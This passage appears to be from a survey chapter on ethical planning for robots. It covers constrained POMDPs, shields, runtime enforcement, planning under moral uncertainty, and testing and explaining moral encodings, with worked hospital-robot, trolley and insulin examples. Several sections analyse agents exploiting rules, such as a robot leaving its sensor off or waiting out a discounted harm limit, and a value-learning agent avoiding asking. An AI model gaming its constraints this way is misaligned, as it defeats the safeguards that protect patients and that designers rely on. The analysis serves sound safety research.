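Their remedy is the recursively constrained POMDP, or RC-POMDP. Let *h_t* be the history of actions and observations up to time *t*, and let *W*(*h_t*) be the expected cost of the actions the agent has already taken, judged by its belief at the time of each one. The policy must satisfy

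*W*(*h_t*) + γ^*t* *V_C*(*b_t*) ≤ *ĉ*

at every history it can produce, and not only at the start. Equivalently, the agent carries an allowance *d*, which starts at *ĉ* and changes after each action to

*d*(*h_t*₊₁) = (*d*(*h_t*) − *C*(*b_t*, *a_t*)) / γ,

where *C*(*b_t*, *a_t*) is the expected cost of the latest action. The expected cost of everything still to come can never exceed the current allowance.

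At the door, with γ = 1 for simplicity, looking has zero cost, so the allowance stays at 0.05. After a "clear" reading, entering has an expected cost of 0.012, so the robot may go in. After a "person" reading, the expected cost is 0.5, so it must stay out. Choosing at random does not relax this limit. If the robot entered after 1 "person" reading in 10, the expected cost before the random choice would be 0.05, but once it had gone in, the history would contain an action with an expected cost of 0.5, which breaks the limit at the next step. This is the idea behind a theorem by Ho and colleagues that if any admissible policy exists, one of the best policies makes no random choices, which is not guaranteed in ordinary C-POMDPs.

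The robot can still strike people, because a "clear" reading is sometimes wrong. Ho and colleagues intend their rule to be stricter than a limit on the average over all histories but less strict than a ban on the worst case. In their benchmark tests, policies for ordinary C-POMDPs often showed the self-destructive behaviour, while their method avoided it and earned competitive rewards.

The designer has to decide what period the limit covers. Each entry on "clear" adds 0.012 toward the limit, so a limit of 0.05 for a whole shift allows four entries and forbids the fifth, even if the robot can see after the first four that it struck no one. A separate limit for each door avoids this, but at twenty doors a day the robot would strike a person about once every five days on average.

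Discounting also makes the allowance grow while the robot does nothing, because the formula divides by γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, the allowance rises from 0.05 to just over 0.5 after 230 harmless steps. If the robot has a "person" reading, cannot take another, and has time to spare, the constraint lets it wait 230 steps and then go in with an even chance of striking someone. Discounting suits rewards that lose value with delay, but an injury in ten minutes is as bad as an injury now, so the modeller should leave harm undiscounted or use a fixed time limit.

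### A reason not to look

People often state rules about risk as thresholds on belief. The hospital might forbid the robot to open a door whenever the robot believes the risk of striking someone exceeds 0.15. In this second constructed example, the robot is rewarded only for deliveries and starts with its usual belief of 0.1.

| Policy | Deliveries | Probability of striking someone | Highest risk at which it enters |
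|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight in | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Look, then enter only on "clear" | 82% | 0.01 | 0.012 |

Both policies obey the rule, but going straight in earns 10 and looking first earns 8.2. The robot therefore does better with its sensor off, even though looking carries no penalty and would prevent nine tenths of the harm. If it looked and the sensor reported "person", it would benefit from a second reading, because "clear" would return its belief that a person is present to 0.1 and the rule would let it in. It has no reason to look again once that belief is below the threshold.

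In an ordinary POMDP, free information never lowers the value of the best policy, because the agent can ignore it. Under the threshold, the robot can't ignore a belief of 0.5 once it has it. An overall limit of 0.15 would not have this effect, because it permits the robot to look and then enter regardless of what it sees. The recursive constraint fixes the first failure but causes the second, because with *ĉ* = 0.15 it allows the robot to go straight in but not to enter after observing "person".

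Lowering the threshold moves the problem to other doors. With a limit of 0.05, the robot has to look before opening this door, but it will still open, without looking, any door where the initial belief is 0.04.

One remedy is to also include a penalty λ for harm in the reward, which gives the robot a separate incentive to avoid it. Looking then reduces the reward from deliveries by 1.8 and the expected penalty by 0.09λ, so the robot looks whenever λ is above 20. Another remedy is to require a reading before every entry, like the rule in classical planning that the robot must check the doorway before it opens the door. The requirement should also specify what counts as a proper reading, or the robot may satisfy it by pointing its sensor at the wall.

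Bramblett and Srivastava (2024), in *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs*, study rules of this form, in which users state their requirements as questions about the agent's belief and leave some numbers open. They prove that the expected cost of such a policy is piecewise constant in those numbers: it stays flat over a range of values and then jumps. In the door example, a robot that must take exactly one reading can only have a belief of 0.012 or 0.5 when it decides, so thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15 produce identical behaviour. If looking is optional, the choice between these thresholds determines whether the robot looks at all.

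### Finding a policy

The linear program that Svegliato and colleagues use has one variable for each state and action. A POMDP has infinitely many possible beliefs, so a program with a variable for each belief and action would be infinitely large. The planner can instead look only a few steps ahead and consider every possible history, but the number of policies grows very quickly with each added step. If the robot can look, wait or enter, and gets one of two readings after each action, it has 31 possible decision points in five steps and more than 600 trillion deterministic policies.

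Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) cites two papers on the computational difficulty of planning. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) showed that planning over unlimited time in a POMDP is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Mundhenk and others (2000) analysed problems with a fixed number of steps. Nallur takes their work to mean that correct behaviour may be computationally impossible even when the agent can partly foresee the future. But with a fixed number of steps, the obstacle is time, since a program could in principle try every policy. Stenseke adds that worst-case results alone don't determine whether a learning method is viable, because that also depends on how the designer represents the task and how much the agent can observe.

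A common way to enforce a limit on expected harm is to turn it back into a penalty with weight λ and adjust λ until the policy meets the limit. At the door, the robot enters after "person" if λ is below 20, with a risk of 0.1, and stays out if λ is above 20, with a risk of 0.01. At exactly 20, the two policies score equally, and the robot can meet a limit of 0.05 exactly only by choosing between them at random, which is why C-POMDP policies can include a coin toss.

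Ho and colleagues instead use point-based dynamic programming, which calculates values for a sample of beliefs, working backwards from later steps to earlier ones. The method suits recursive constraints because the best policy from the start then contains the best policy for each later situation, given the remaining allowance. In an ordinary C-POMDP, the right choice after seeing rocks depends on what the rover would have done if it had seen none, and how much of its allowance it would have used, so earlier dynamic programming methods for C-POMDPs don't guarantee the best policy. Even for RC-POMDPs, the program's answer is approximate.

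### Shields

A designer can also leave the planner unchanged and block its dangerous choices. An early version is the ethical governor, a module that checks each proposed action against a set of rules before the robot carries it out. Svegliato and colleagues object that a governor checks only the immediate step. A governor would let the robot drive into an annex with an empty battery and stop it only when it reached for the oxygen pump's plug.

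A shield removes any action after which the agent could no longer be sure of staying safe from then on, and the planner chooses among the rest. *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) studies the underlying safety problem for an agent that can't see the whole state and faces an opponent it doesn't control. The agent has to maximise its expected value while keeping to a separate safety specification.

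*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2024) adds shields to a planner that handles very large POMDPs by simulating possible futures at each step. Simulation can miss rare harms. If such a planner drew 100 sample states from a belief of 0.012 that someone is behind the door, it would have about a 29% chance of drawing none with a person in it, and entering would then appear to carry no risk. A shield doesn't depend on which states are drawn, because it is computed from the model.

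A strict shield is easier to compute than a full policy because it needs only a list of the states that the agent can't rule out, though 20 states already give about a million possible lists. It also blocks any action that could cause harm, so a robot with an imperfect sensor would never be able to enter the ward. A shield that allows a small believed risk would let the robot in, but the robot would again have an incentive not to look, unless the shield also blocked the door until the robot had taken a reading.

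In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dargasz (2025) describes a delivery robot that crosses a narrow bridge, where it may push people into the water and people sometimes fall in by themselves. Because a shield can't make an agent help anyone, the thesis proposes a shield for the duty not to push people and a separately trained neural network for the duty to rescue them. A reasoning module derives these duties from facts such as "someone is in the water" and ranks them if they conflict. It learns both the rules and the ranking from a judge's corrections. Early tests in simulated bridge worlds succeeded, but Dargasz discusses the approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a weakness. If the robot is in fog and has a belief of 0.5 that someone is in the water, a rule that starts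 from a plain fact gives no guidance on whether to abandon the delivery and search.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a less preventive approach that corrects the system while it runs. It divides situations into three regions according to a set of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. In the ethics-respectful region, no rule applies. In the ethics-critical region, a rule applies and a sequence of corrective actions can still return the system to an acceptable state. The ethics-disregarding region contains unacceptable situations from which the system cannot recover. Briefly unplugging a pump would count as ethics-critical, because the robot can plug it in again, while striking someone could put the robot in the ethics-disregarding region at once.

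This kind of enforcement permits temporary violations that a shield would prevent, which makes it more practical but less safe. It also assumes that the rules cover everything that matters. When the state is hidden, it depends on the sensor too. If the sensor wrongly reports that a doorway is clear, a rule about people in doorways doesn't apply, so the enforcer finds nothing to correct until the robot has hit someone.

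## Planning when the moral standard is uncertain or disputed

A limit on the risk of striking someone makes sense only once the designers have settled how bad striking someone is. Even then, the hospital robot may not know whether a patient would rather have her medicine on time or sleep through the night, and its designers may disagree about whether it should ever be allowed to deceive her.

### Moral preferences as a hidden fact

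In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can't directly observe some facts about the world, such as whether somebody is behind a door. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) also treats the true utility function as hidden. The agent keeps a belief about which of several possible functions is the true one, as it does about other hidden facts. Asking a person is then an action like using a sensor, and it has value whenever the answer could change what the agent does.

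Their first example is "cake or death", a problem from Stuart Armstrong. An agent doesn't know whether it is right to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it considers the two equally likely. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows the answer.

| Policy | Value if baking is right | Value if killing is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
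| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent asks, because asking has a higher expected value than either baking or killing unless the agent is already certain which is right. If *p* is the probability it assigns to killing being right, baking is worth 1 − *p*, killing is worth 3*p*, and asking is worth 1 + 2*p*.

The result is less reassuring when the agent can't ask, because it then kills whenever *p* is above 1/4. At even odds, it also kills without asking if asking would reduce its reward by more than 0.5. It does so because the model gives wrongful killing a value of 0, the same as baking a cake when baking is wrong. If wrongful killing were worth −3, killing at even odds would have an expected value of 0, and an agent that couldn't ask would bake.

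Armstrong used the problem to show how an agent that learns its values can go wrong. His agent maximises a mixture of the possible utility functions, weighted by their current probabilities. It can foresee that an answer will change the mixture, and may avoid asking because the choices it would then make score badly under its current mixture. It may also predict the answer without changing its belief about what is right. Abel and colleagues avoid both problems by making the true utility function part of the hidden state. An answer then changes the agent's belief but not its objective, so the agent can't make its task easier by staying ignorant. Since the true utility function determines the answer, predicting the answer also means predicting the function.

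### The burning room

In a second example, a person tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. The short route is fast, but if there is a fire, it destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route avoids the flames, but the object burns with probability 0.05 before the robot arrives. Asking the person which they care about more carries a penalty of 0.5.

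When there is a fire, Abel and colleagues value the long route at 5.7, whatever the person prefers. They value the short route at 6.5 if the person prefers the object and −11 if the person prefers the robot. They conclude that the robot should ask when there is a fire. By their figures, ignoring discounting, asking is best only if the robot assigns a probability between 0.625 and about 0.97 to the person preferring the object. At even odds, asking has a value of 5.6, which is less than 5.7, so the robot should take the long route without asking.

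The figures also rest on inconsistent assumptions. The −11 is calculated as if the object is lost when the robot burns, but the 6.5 as if it is saved anyway. Including the penalty of 10 for losing the object would reduce the 5.7 to 5.2. If the object always survives the short route, asking at even odds is worth 5.35 and is the best choice. If the object burns with the robot, the short route is worth at most −0.5, even when the person prefers the object. The long route is then better whatever the person prefers, so the robot has no reason to ask.

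### Is there a true reward to find?

One objection is that there may be no true utility function. In the burning room, the hidden fact is what one person prefers, which is an ordinary fact about that person. In cake or death, the hidden fact is what is morally right, and the model assumes that the companion can't be mistaken about it. A designer who doubts that there is such a moral fact can still use the method by reading "true" as "what this patient wants".

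That reply fails when people disagree, as the patient and the surgeon do about the robot's horn, because the state then contains no single hidden preference. Abel and colleagues list this as an open problem. They suggest that either one person teaches the agent and takes responsibility for its actions, or the agent learns everyone's preferences and maximises some combination of them. Combining preferences, like adding up people's ratings, requires a common scale.

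Another objection is that the designer determines much of the outcome in advance by choosing the possible utility functions and their starting probabilities. Evidence can correct a low probability. If the robot gives a 1% chance to the patient minding being woken, three independent "yes" answers that are each 90% reliable raise it to 88%. But no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the robot will never discover a preference the designer left out. Abel and colleagues expect methods for learning from demonstrations, feedback and language to help, though these methods also need a set of possible preferences to search.

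The prior also determines which experiments the agent is willing to perform. Abel and colleagues say their agent wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments to learn whether they are wrong, because it avoids ways of learning that might have very low utility. This is true only if the agent already assigns some probability to a utility function under which the experiments are very bad. In the cake or death problem, none of the agent's possible utility functions treats killing as very bad.

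Asking the companion which option is right can't determine how much each option should be worth relative to the other. The designer decided that killing three people is worth 3 if killing is right, and that a cake is worth 1 if baking is right. If the cake were worth 10 instead, an agent that can't ask and considers both options equally likely to be right would bake, because the expected value of baking would be 5 and that of killing would still be 1.5. The companion's answers would be the same in both models.

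### Choosing what one could defend afterwards

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure called hypothetical retrospection, which doesn't require measuring everything on one scale. Before acting, a person imagines each possible outcome and asks whether the choice would still be defensible looking back from it. A bad result alone doesn't make a choice indefensible, since the person may have had good reason to take the risk.

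In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Simon Kolker and colleagues turned this into a program. For each possible outcome of each action, it generates an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument for another action defeats it if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
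2. Was this action more likely than the other to violate that principle?

When the principle is to maximise utility, the questions become whether this outcome was worse and whether this action's expected utility was lower. The program picks the action with the highest acceptability, the paper's term for the total probability of an action's undefeated outcomes.

Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. Kolker and colleagues put the holiday in a higher "utility class" than the apple, so no number of apples can equal it.

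| Imagined outcome | Strongest complaint | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the apple | The toss could have won the holiday | None, since the apple offered no chance of a holiday | Defeated |
| Tossed, heads | None | Not needed | Stands |
| Tossed, tails | The apple was certain | The toss had a 50% chance of something far better | Stands |

The toss has an acceptability of 1 and the apple 0, so the program tosses the coin.

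If gambling is forbidden, taking the apple defeats both outcomes of the toss, while winning the holiday still defeats taking the apple. As the paper describes the method, both actions then have an acceptability of 0, so neither is preferred. The printed algorithm, however, keeps both arguments when they would defeat each other under different theories. The apple then has an acceptability of 1 and the toss 0.5, so the program selects the apple. Anyone who implements the method has to choose between these versions.

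The paper's main test is a university library system. A student is looking for help the night before an exam, and the system's records show that everyone else on the course borrowed the same book. Recommending it raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54 but uses the other students' data without consent, and there is a 5% chance that they will find out. If passing has a utility of 1 and being found out has a utility of −1, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.49, and the program recommends it. If being found out has a utility of −5, the expected utility falls to 0.29, just below the 0.3 for saying nothing, and the program makes no recommendation. It also makes none if a rule forbids misuse of data, even when only passing has a utility.

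In the first two tests, the program makes the same choice as an expected-utility maximiser. With one theory and one class of utilities, it always does so if a single action has the highest expected utility. That action survives every complaint because of the second question. Any other action has a lower expected utility, so at least one of its outcomes is worse than some outcome of the best action, and that outcome's argument fails. Hypothetical retrospection can therefore differ from expected-utility maximisation only when there are several theories or several classes.

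Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the classes are as rigid as ranked values. The program would choose a one-in-a-million chance of the holiday over a lifetime's supply of apples.

### A planner for several theories

The 2023 program compares single actions whose outcomes are listed in advance. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, by the same four researchers, extends the method to policies in a *multi-moral MDP*. This model has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP and a fixed number of steps, but it replaces the reward function with a set of moral theories, each with a rank.

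Each theory measures moral worth in its own way. Utilitarianism assigns numbers to outcomes and averages them, weighted by probability. An absolute ban on theft has only two values, "violated" and "not violated", and any chance of a theft counts as a violation. The modeller has to choose the values and how to combine them with probabilities, because philosophers' examples often don't settle these choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that many debates in ethics use cases in which everyone knows exactly what will happen.

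A theory with a higher rank takes priority. If one policy has a better expected outcome than another under that theory, lower-ranked theories can't be used to argue that the second policy is preferable. Theories of equal rank can all be used to criticise a policy. This resembles the ranked values that Grandi and colleagues use in classical planning, except that here the outcomes are uncertain.

The planner works in two stages. The first is a version of AO*, a search method that expands only the parts of a problem that look promising:

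1. Start from the initial state, with an estimate of the best result each theory could hope for.
2. For each state and time step reached so far, work out what each action could achieve by every theory, given the options that follow it.
3. Discard any option that is over the budget for ordinary costs, if there is one.
4. Discard any option if another is at least as good by every measure and better by one.
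5. Expand the states that the remaining options lead to, and repeat until no unexplored state could matter and the values stop changing.

In the second stage, the planner lists every course of events each remaining policy could produce and compares them by hypothetical retrospection. It picks the policy with the lowest *non-acceptability*, which the paper describes as the probability of ending up with a choice one can't defend. If several policies tie, it picks the one with the lowest cost.

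The budget prevents the system from neglecting its task in order to act morally. Without it, a system that manages a company's investments might keep giving to charity until the company was bankrupt. Policies can also depend on the time step, so the system can give for a while and then return to managing investments.

### Hal and Carla

The test case comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will probably die without more. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it.

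In a small version of the problem, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, his probability of dying is 0.6 each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, the probabilities are 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting, so utilitarianism favours stealing, but an absolute ban on theft favours waiting.

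The experiments use a longer version with 20 steps of ten minutes. Hal may be caught on the way, and he can leave Carla money before taking the insulin. A large payment covers the insulin's cost with probability 0.7 and a small one with probability 0.1. Carla has a 10% chance of dying at each step without her insulin. The times below are averages of five runs on a 2020 laptop.

| Theories, by rank | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
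|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, equal | Steal | 0.109 | 52.2 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 | 53.0 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 | 66.4 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 | 70.2 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, equal; then Carla's welfare | Steal, leaving the large payment | 0.147 | 77.0 |

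A compromise between Hal and Carla is possible only when they rank equally. If Carla ranks higher, Hal may not expose her to any risk, however likely he is to die, whereas if Hal ranks higher, even the slightest improvement in his chances justifies any risk to her.

Adding a ban on stealing with equal rank raises non-acceptability but doesn't change the choice. The rise is small, probably because Hal often dies or is caught before he can steal anything, and the ban gives no grounds for objecting to those outcomes.

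The rule about compensation raises the figure from 0 to 0.147 when the last run is compared with the third row, which is the nearest comparison. According to the paper, allowing compensation partly restores acceptability, since the figure falls from 0.237 to 0.147. But those two figures aren't comparable, because the last run also moves Carla's welfare to a lower rank.

In two further runs, every step cost 1 and Hal had a budget of 18.5 to obtain insulin. Waiting for the delivery takes 20 steps, which exceeded the budget. The planner chose the policy within the budget that was best for Carla. A ban on stealing left the non-acceptability at 0, presumably because every policy within the budget involved some chance of theft, so no alternative satisfied the ban better. A tight budget can thus prevent a moral rule from affecting the choice of policy, even if no one has decided to drop the rule.

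Adding a third theory increased the running time from 52–66 milliseconds to 70–77 milliseconds. In these small problems, the planner expanded the same 243 of 286 combinations of state and time, and compared eight policies, whether it used two theories or three. In larger problems, more theories would usually leave more policies that no other policy beats on every measure. The number of possible courses of events can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. Eight policies with 100 courses of events each would require 280,000 pairwise comparisons for every theory. Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny, and suggest sampling courses of events to make it faster.

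### Adding up theories

A simpler approach is to give each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct, and maximise the average of their verdicts. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, write this as a reward function,

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = Σ *Cᵢ* *Wᵢ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*),

where *Cᵢ* is the credence in theory *i* and *Wᵢ* is its choice-worthiness, a number for how good it considers the step. Any ordinary planner can then find the best policy. An agent with a hidden utility function does the same thing once it has nothing more to learn.

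The method's recommendation depends on how each theory's scores are scaled. In the switch case, with five people on the main track and one on the side track, suppose each death scores −1 under utilitarianism, while under deontology pulling the lever scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. The agent pulls the lever if its credence in deontology is below 0.8. If pulling the lever instead scores −10 under deontology, the threshold falls to about 0.29. Deontology ranks the two options in the same order either way, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between −1 and −10.

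A theory with extreme stakes can also outweigh the others. If Hal's designers give a credence of 0.001 to a theory that scores theft at −1,000,000, that theory contributes −1,000 to the value of stealing, while the utilitarian case for stealing in the small version is worth 3.4. MacAskill (2019) argues more generally in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* that philosophers have been too simplistic in drawing practical lessons from moral uncertainty.

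### Letting theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative is to treat theories as voters whose influence depends on their credence and not on the size of the values they assign. In *Nash voting*, each theory gets a budget of votes proportional to its credence, and a policy learns to spend them on the outcomes that theory ranks highest. In a single decision, however, each policy spends its whole budget on the theory's top-ranked option, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether one life is at stake or a thousand. When one budget had to cover two trolley decisions, the policies saved some votes for the more serious case.

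Nash voting can also fail to select a compromise. In one test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. Pushing was the best option under utilitarianism, and doing nothing was the best under deontology. Diverting was an acceptable second choice under both, but Nash voting almost never selected it.

*Variance voting* avoids tactical voting by using each theory's actual preferences, rescaled so that they vary by the same amount on average. With ten people in the larger group and equal credences, rescaling the preferences for this decision alone gives diverting a score of 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27, so the agent diverts the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent may meet, which gives a theory more influence when more is at stake. If they rescaled each choice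 between two options separately, every theory would have the same influence in every such choice.

The weakness of variance voting is that adding an option every theory rejects can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" button to the switch case, scored −300 by utilitarianism and −10 by deontology. Both theories reject it, but it widens the range of utilitarian scores far more, so the difference between one death and five becomes very small after normalization. If this is the only decision, the agent pulls the lever when its credence in deontology is below 0.5, but adding the button lowers that threshold to about 0.11.

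Both theories prefer the lever to the button, so deleting the button from the list of options would solve this case. Kolker and colleagues' planner discards such options before it compares policies. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in more complex cases. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no deterministic voting system can always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter decides everything.

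### Which objections each method answers

Hypothetical retrospection avoids the problem of scale because it uses only which of two results a theory ranks higher, so multiplying a theory's numbers by a million changes nothing. For the same reason, raising the stakes has no effect unless it changes how a theory orders the outcomes or the policies. Suppose waiting in Hal's small example risked a hundred deaths instead of one, so that every outcome of stealing was better than the bad outcome of waiting. Raising the number to a thousand, with the same probability, would not make waiting any harder to defend.

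The planner's choice can also depend on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. The 2025 paper calls non-acceptability a probability, but its formula multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of arguments that attack it. In a constructed example based on the small version, Hal either steals at once or waits, and utilitarianism and the ban on theft have equal rank. The planner merges outcomes that have the same moral worth, so waiting has two outcomes, one in which Hal lives and one in which he dies. Both of these outcomes attack every outcome of stealing because neither involves theft, so stealing scores 2. The only outcome of stealing that is better than Hal's death is the one in which both people live, so waiting has the lower score, 0.84, and the planner chooses it.

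Suppose the modeller describes Carla's reaction in more detail. If both live, she is equally likely not to notice the theft (0), to be annoyed (−1) or to be frightened (−2). Stealing is slightly worse than before, but three outcomes instead of one now attack Hal's death. Waiting therefore scores 3 × 0.84 = 2.52, and the planner chooses to steal. Counting at most one attack per theory on each outcome would prevent this, because stealing would score 1 and waiting 0.84 with or without the added detail.

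| Method | Needs a common scale | Risk of domination | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden utility function | Yes | By a possible utility function with extreme numbers | Can't learn a preference outside the prior |
| Weighted sum of theories | Yes | By a theory with extreme numbers | Changing a theory's units changes the choice |
| Nash voting | No | By the theory with the highest credence | May ignore stakes and rule out compromise |
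| Variance voting | No | Reduced by rescaling | An unwanted option can change the choice |
| Retrospection, equal ranks | No | None from extreme numbers | Higher stakes count only if they change an ordering; the printed formula depends on how outcomes are divided |
| Retrospection, different ranks | No | By the highest-ranked theory, however small the benefit | Can't represent degrees of credence |

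Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, proposes that how theories are compared should depend on their content, including the ideas that justify their values. On this view, a designer might add up the values assigned by two versions of utilitarianism that both count deaths, but would treat an absolute ban on theft differently. Ecoffet and Lehman also recommend adding up the values of any theories that share a scale before the vote.

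A designer may be just as unsure about these methods as about the moral theories. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Moral uncertainty* calls this the regress problem, because a method for choosing between methods would raise the same question. In practice, someone has to pick a method and take responsibility for it.

Some uncertainty doesn't need such a method, because the agent could resolve it by asking someone. Hal's model has no action for asking Carla whether he may have the insulin. If she were at home and said yes, taking it would not be theft, and the ban would not apply. A designer can therefore represent what particular people want as a hidden fact the agent can ask about, and use separate moral theories only for disagreements that no answer would settle.

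## Testing the encoding and explaining its verdicts

Whoever is responsible for a robot's moral rules needs a way to find mistakes in them before those mistakes hurt someone. The usual planning benchmarks don't help much with this. Klassen and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the International Planning Competition's problems assume that the state records everything relevant and that the goal includes everything people want. They called for safety benchmarks like those that reinforcement learning researchers already had. A designer can start with a few small cases whose verdicts people agree on and a list of changes to try on each.

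### A test procedure

The switch case is a good first test because people who disagree about what the bystander should do still agree about what each principle implies. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* encodes it with three true-or-false facts: 5willdie, 1willdie and done. At the start only 5willdie is true, and the goal is to make done true. Refraining makes done true. Pulling the lever makes done and 1willdie true and 5willdie false. Each death is worth −1, each survival 1, and both actions 0.

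| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Refrain | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |

Once the program gives these six verdicts, the designer makes one change at a time, runs every case again and records which verdicts differ. Writing down the expected result beforehand helps, since almost any verdict can seem reasonable afterwards.

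| Change | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Change a morally irrelevant detail | Same verdicts | The verdict depends on how the modeller wrote the actions |
| Split one fact into two, or merge two into one | Same verdicts | The model counts a harm twice, or lumps different harms together |
| Add an idle action | Same verdicts, unless the delay matters | Later harm counts for less, or the checker changes the timing of other actions |
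| Raise and lower each value | Verdicts change only where someone can defend the change | A number that nobody chose carefully decides the case |
| Raise and lower each probability | Verdicts stay the same across all plausible estimates | The verdict rests on an estimate that nobody has checked |

An irrelevant detail can change the verdict. Suppose the modeller adds 5willdie to the effects of refraining. This changes no state, because 5willdie is already true. But do-no-harm, as the 2022 paper defines it, now forbids refraining as well as pulling, since both have 5willdie as an effect. The subset test would still permit refraining, just as it permitted the robot to cut the power to a pump that was already off.

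Merging facts can hide differences between outcomes. If a single fact, someone-awake, replaces a separate fact for each patient, waking one patient counts as being as bad as waking the whole ward. Splitting a fact can inflate a harm. If patient-injured, worth −10, is split into leg-broken and patient-in-pain, and each keeps the −10, the same injury totals −20. Splitting can also change what counts as a means, as it did in the footbridge case when the encoding separated the man's death from his position.

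An idle action should make a difference in the switch case if the bystander waits until the trolley has passed the switch, but not at the fire door, where a discounted limit on harm let the robot wait and then take a risk it couldn't have taken at once.

The fire door example also shows how to vary the numbers. With the original penalty of 100 for striking someone, the robot enters only after a "clear" reading. It behaves the same way for any penalty between 20 and 820 or, if the penalty stays at 100, for any starting probability between about 0.012 and 0.5. The designers therefore don't need to argue over whether the penalty should be 100 or 200. But because the number of people struck still rises with the starting probability, they must record the risk as well as the choice.

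### Tracing a verdict to its reasons

An encoding can produce correct verdicts and still contain a serious error. The 2022 paper's printed definition of "bad" has its inequality reversed, so that a fact is bad if its value is above zero. A program that copied this definition would still produce all six verdicts in the first table. It would forbid pulling the lever under do-no-harm, but its reason would be that pulling causes the five to survive. Checking the reasons for the verdicts would reveal the mistake, and so would adding the footbridge case, because deontology would then permit the push.

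To find those reasons, the method writes each principle as a formula about the plan. Suppose a hospital robot's plan is to greet a patient, lie to her about a pill and block a fire exit, and the modeller has marked the last two actions as bad. Under deontology the formula is

¬Bad(greet) ∧ ¬Bad(lie) ∧ ¬Bad(block).

The program then works in three steps:

1. It finds the smallest sets of statements that would make the formula false. There are three, each containing one statement: Bad(greet), Bad(lie) or Bad(block).
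2. It keeps the sets that are true of this plan, which leaves Bad(lie) and Bad(block). Each is a *sufficient reason* for the verdict.
3. It looks for a smallest set that contains at least one statement from every sufficient reason. Here that set is Bad(lie) and Bad(block) together, which the paper calls the *necessary reasons*.

Any one sufficient reason explains why the plan is impermissible, but the user needs the necessary reasons to know what to fix. For example, a robot that lies and blocks the exit would still be blocking the exit if it only stopped lying.

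Under do-no-harm, a sufficient reason has two parts. Pulling the lever, for example, is impermissible because the man's death is bad and because the plan causes it. The paper's explanation gives only the second part, which suits a user who can change the plan but not the values. A designer looking for errors needs both parts, since the value assigned to the death may be wrong.

### Comparing the plan with an alternative

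People often want to know why a robot did one thing rather than another. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) answers such questions by generating a plan for the alternative. In its example, taken from the film *Robot & Frank*, a care robot is trying to get an elderly man to exercise. It can beg him, which is morally neutral, or it can do something morally bad and lie that its owners will decommission it if he stays unhealthy.

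Suppose the robot plans to lie, and a moderator asks why it doesn't beg instead. The program creates a new version of the planning task that requires begging and rules out lying, and gives it to the same planner. The program then reports that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, whereas the alternative is permissible because begging is not bad.

In the 2022 version, the new task must also satisfy an ethical principle that the user chooses. If no plan can satisfy both the suggestion and the principle, the program drops the principle and plans again to show what is wrong with the suggestion. Users can ask why the plan includes an action, leaves one out or puts two in a certain order, and can then repeat the question under another principle.

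One of the paper's examples shows how such a comparison can mislead. A railway conductor asks why the program did not pull the lever, and chooses utilitarianism for the comparison. The explanation is that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm and that pulling is permissible under utilitarianism. It omits that utilitarianism forbids refraining. Judging both plans by the same principle would fix this.

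The researchers tested the explanations in an online study. They recruited 300 people and excluded anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30, which left 245, although the reported sizes of the six groups add up to 242. Each participant read the switch case and a robot's verdict on it, with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Half of the explanations also covered the alternative action. Participants then rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts on the footbridge case.

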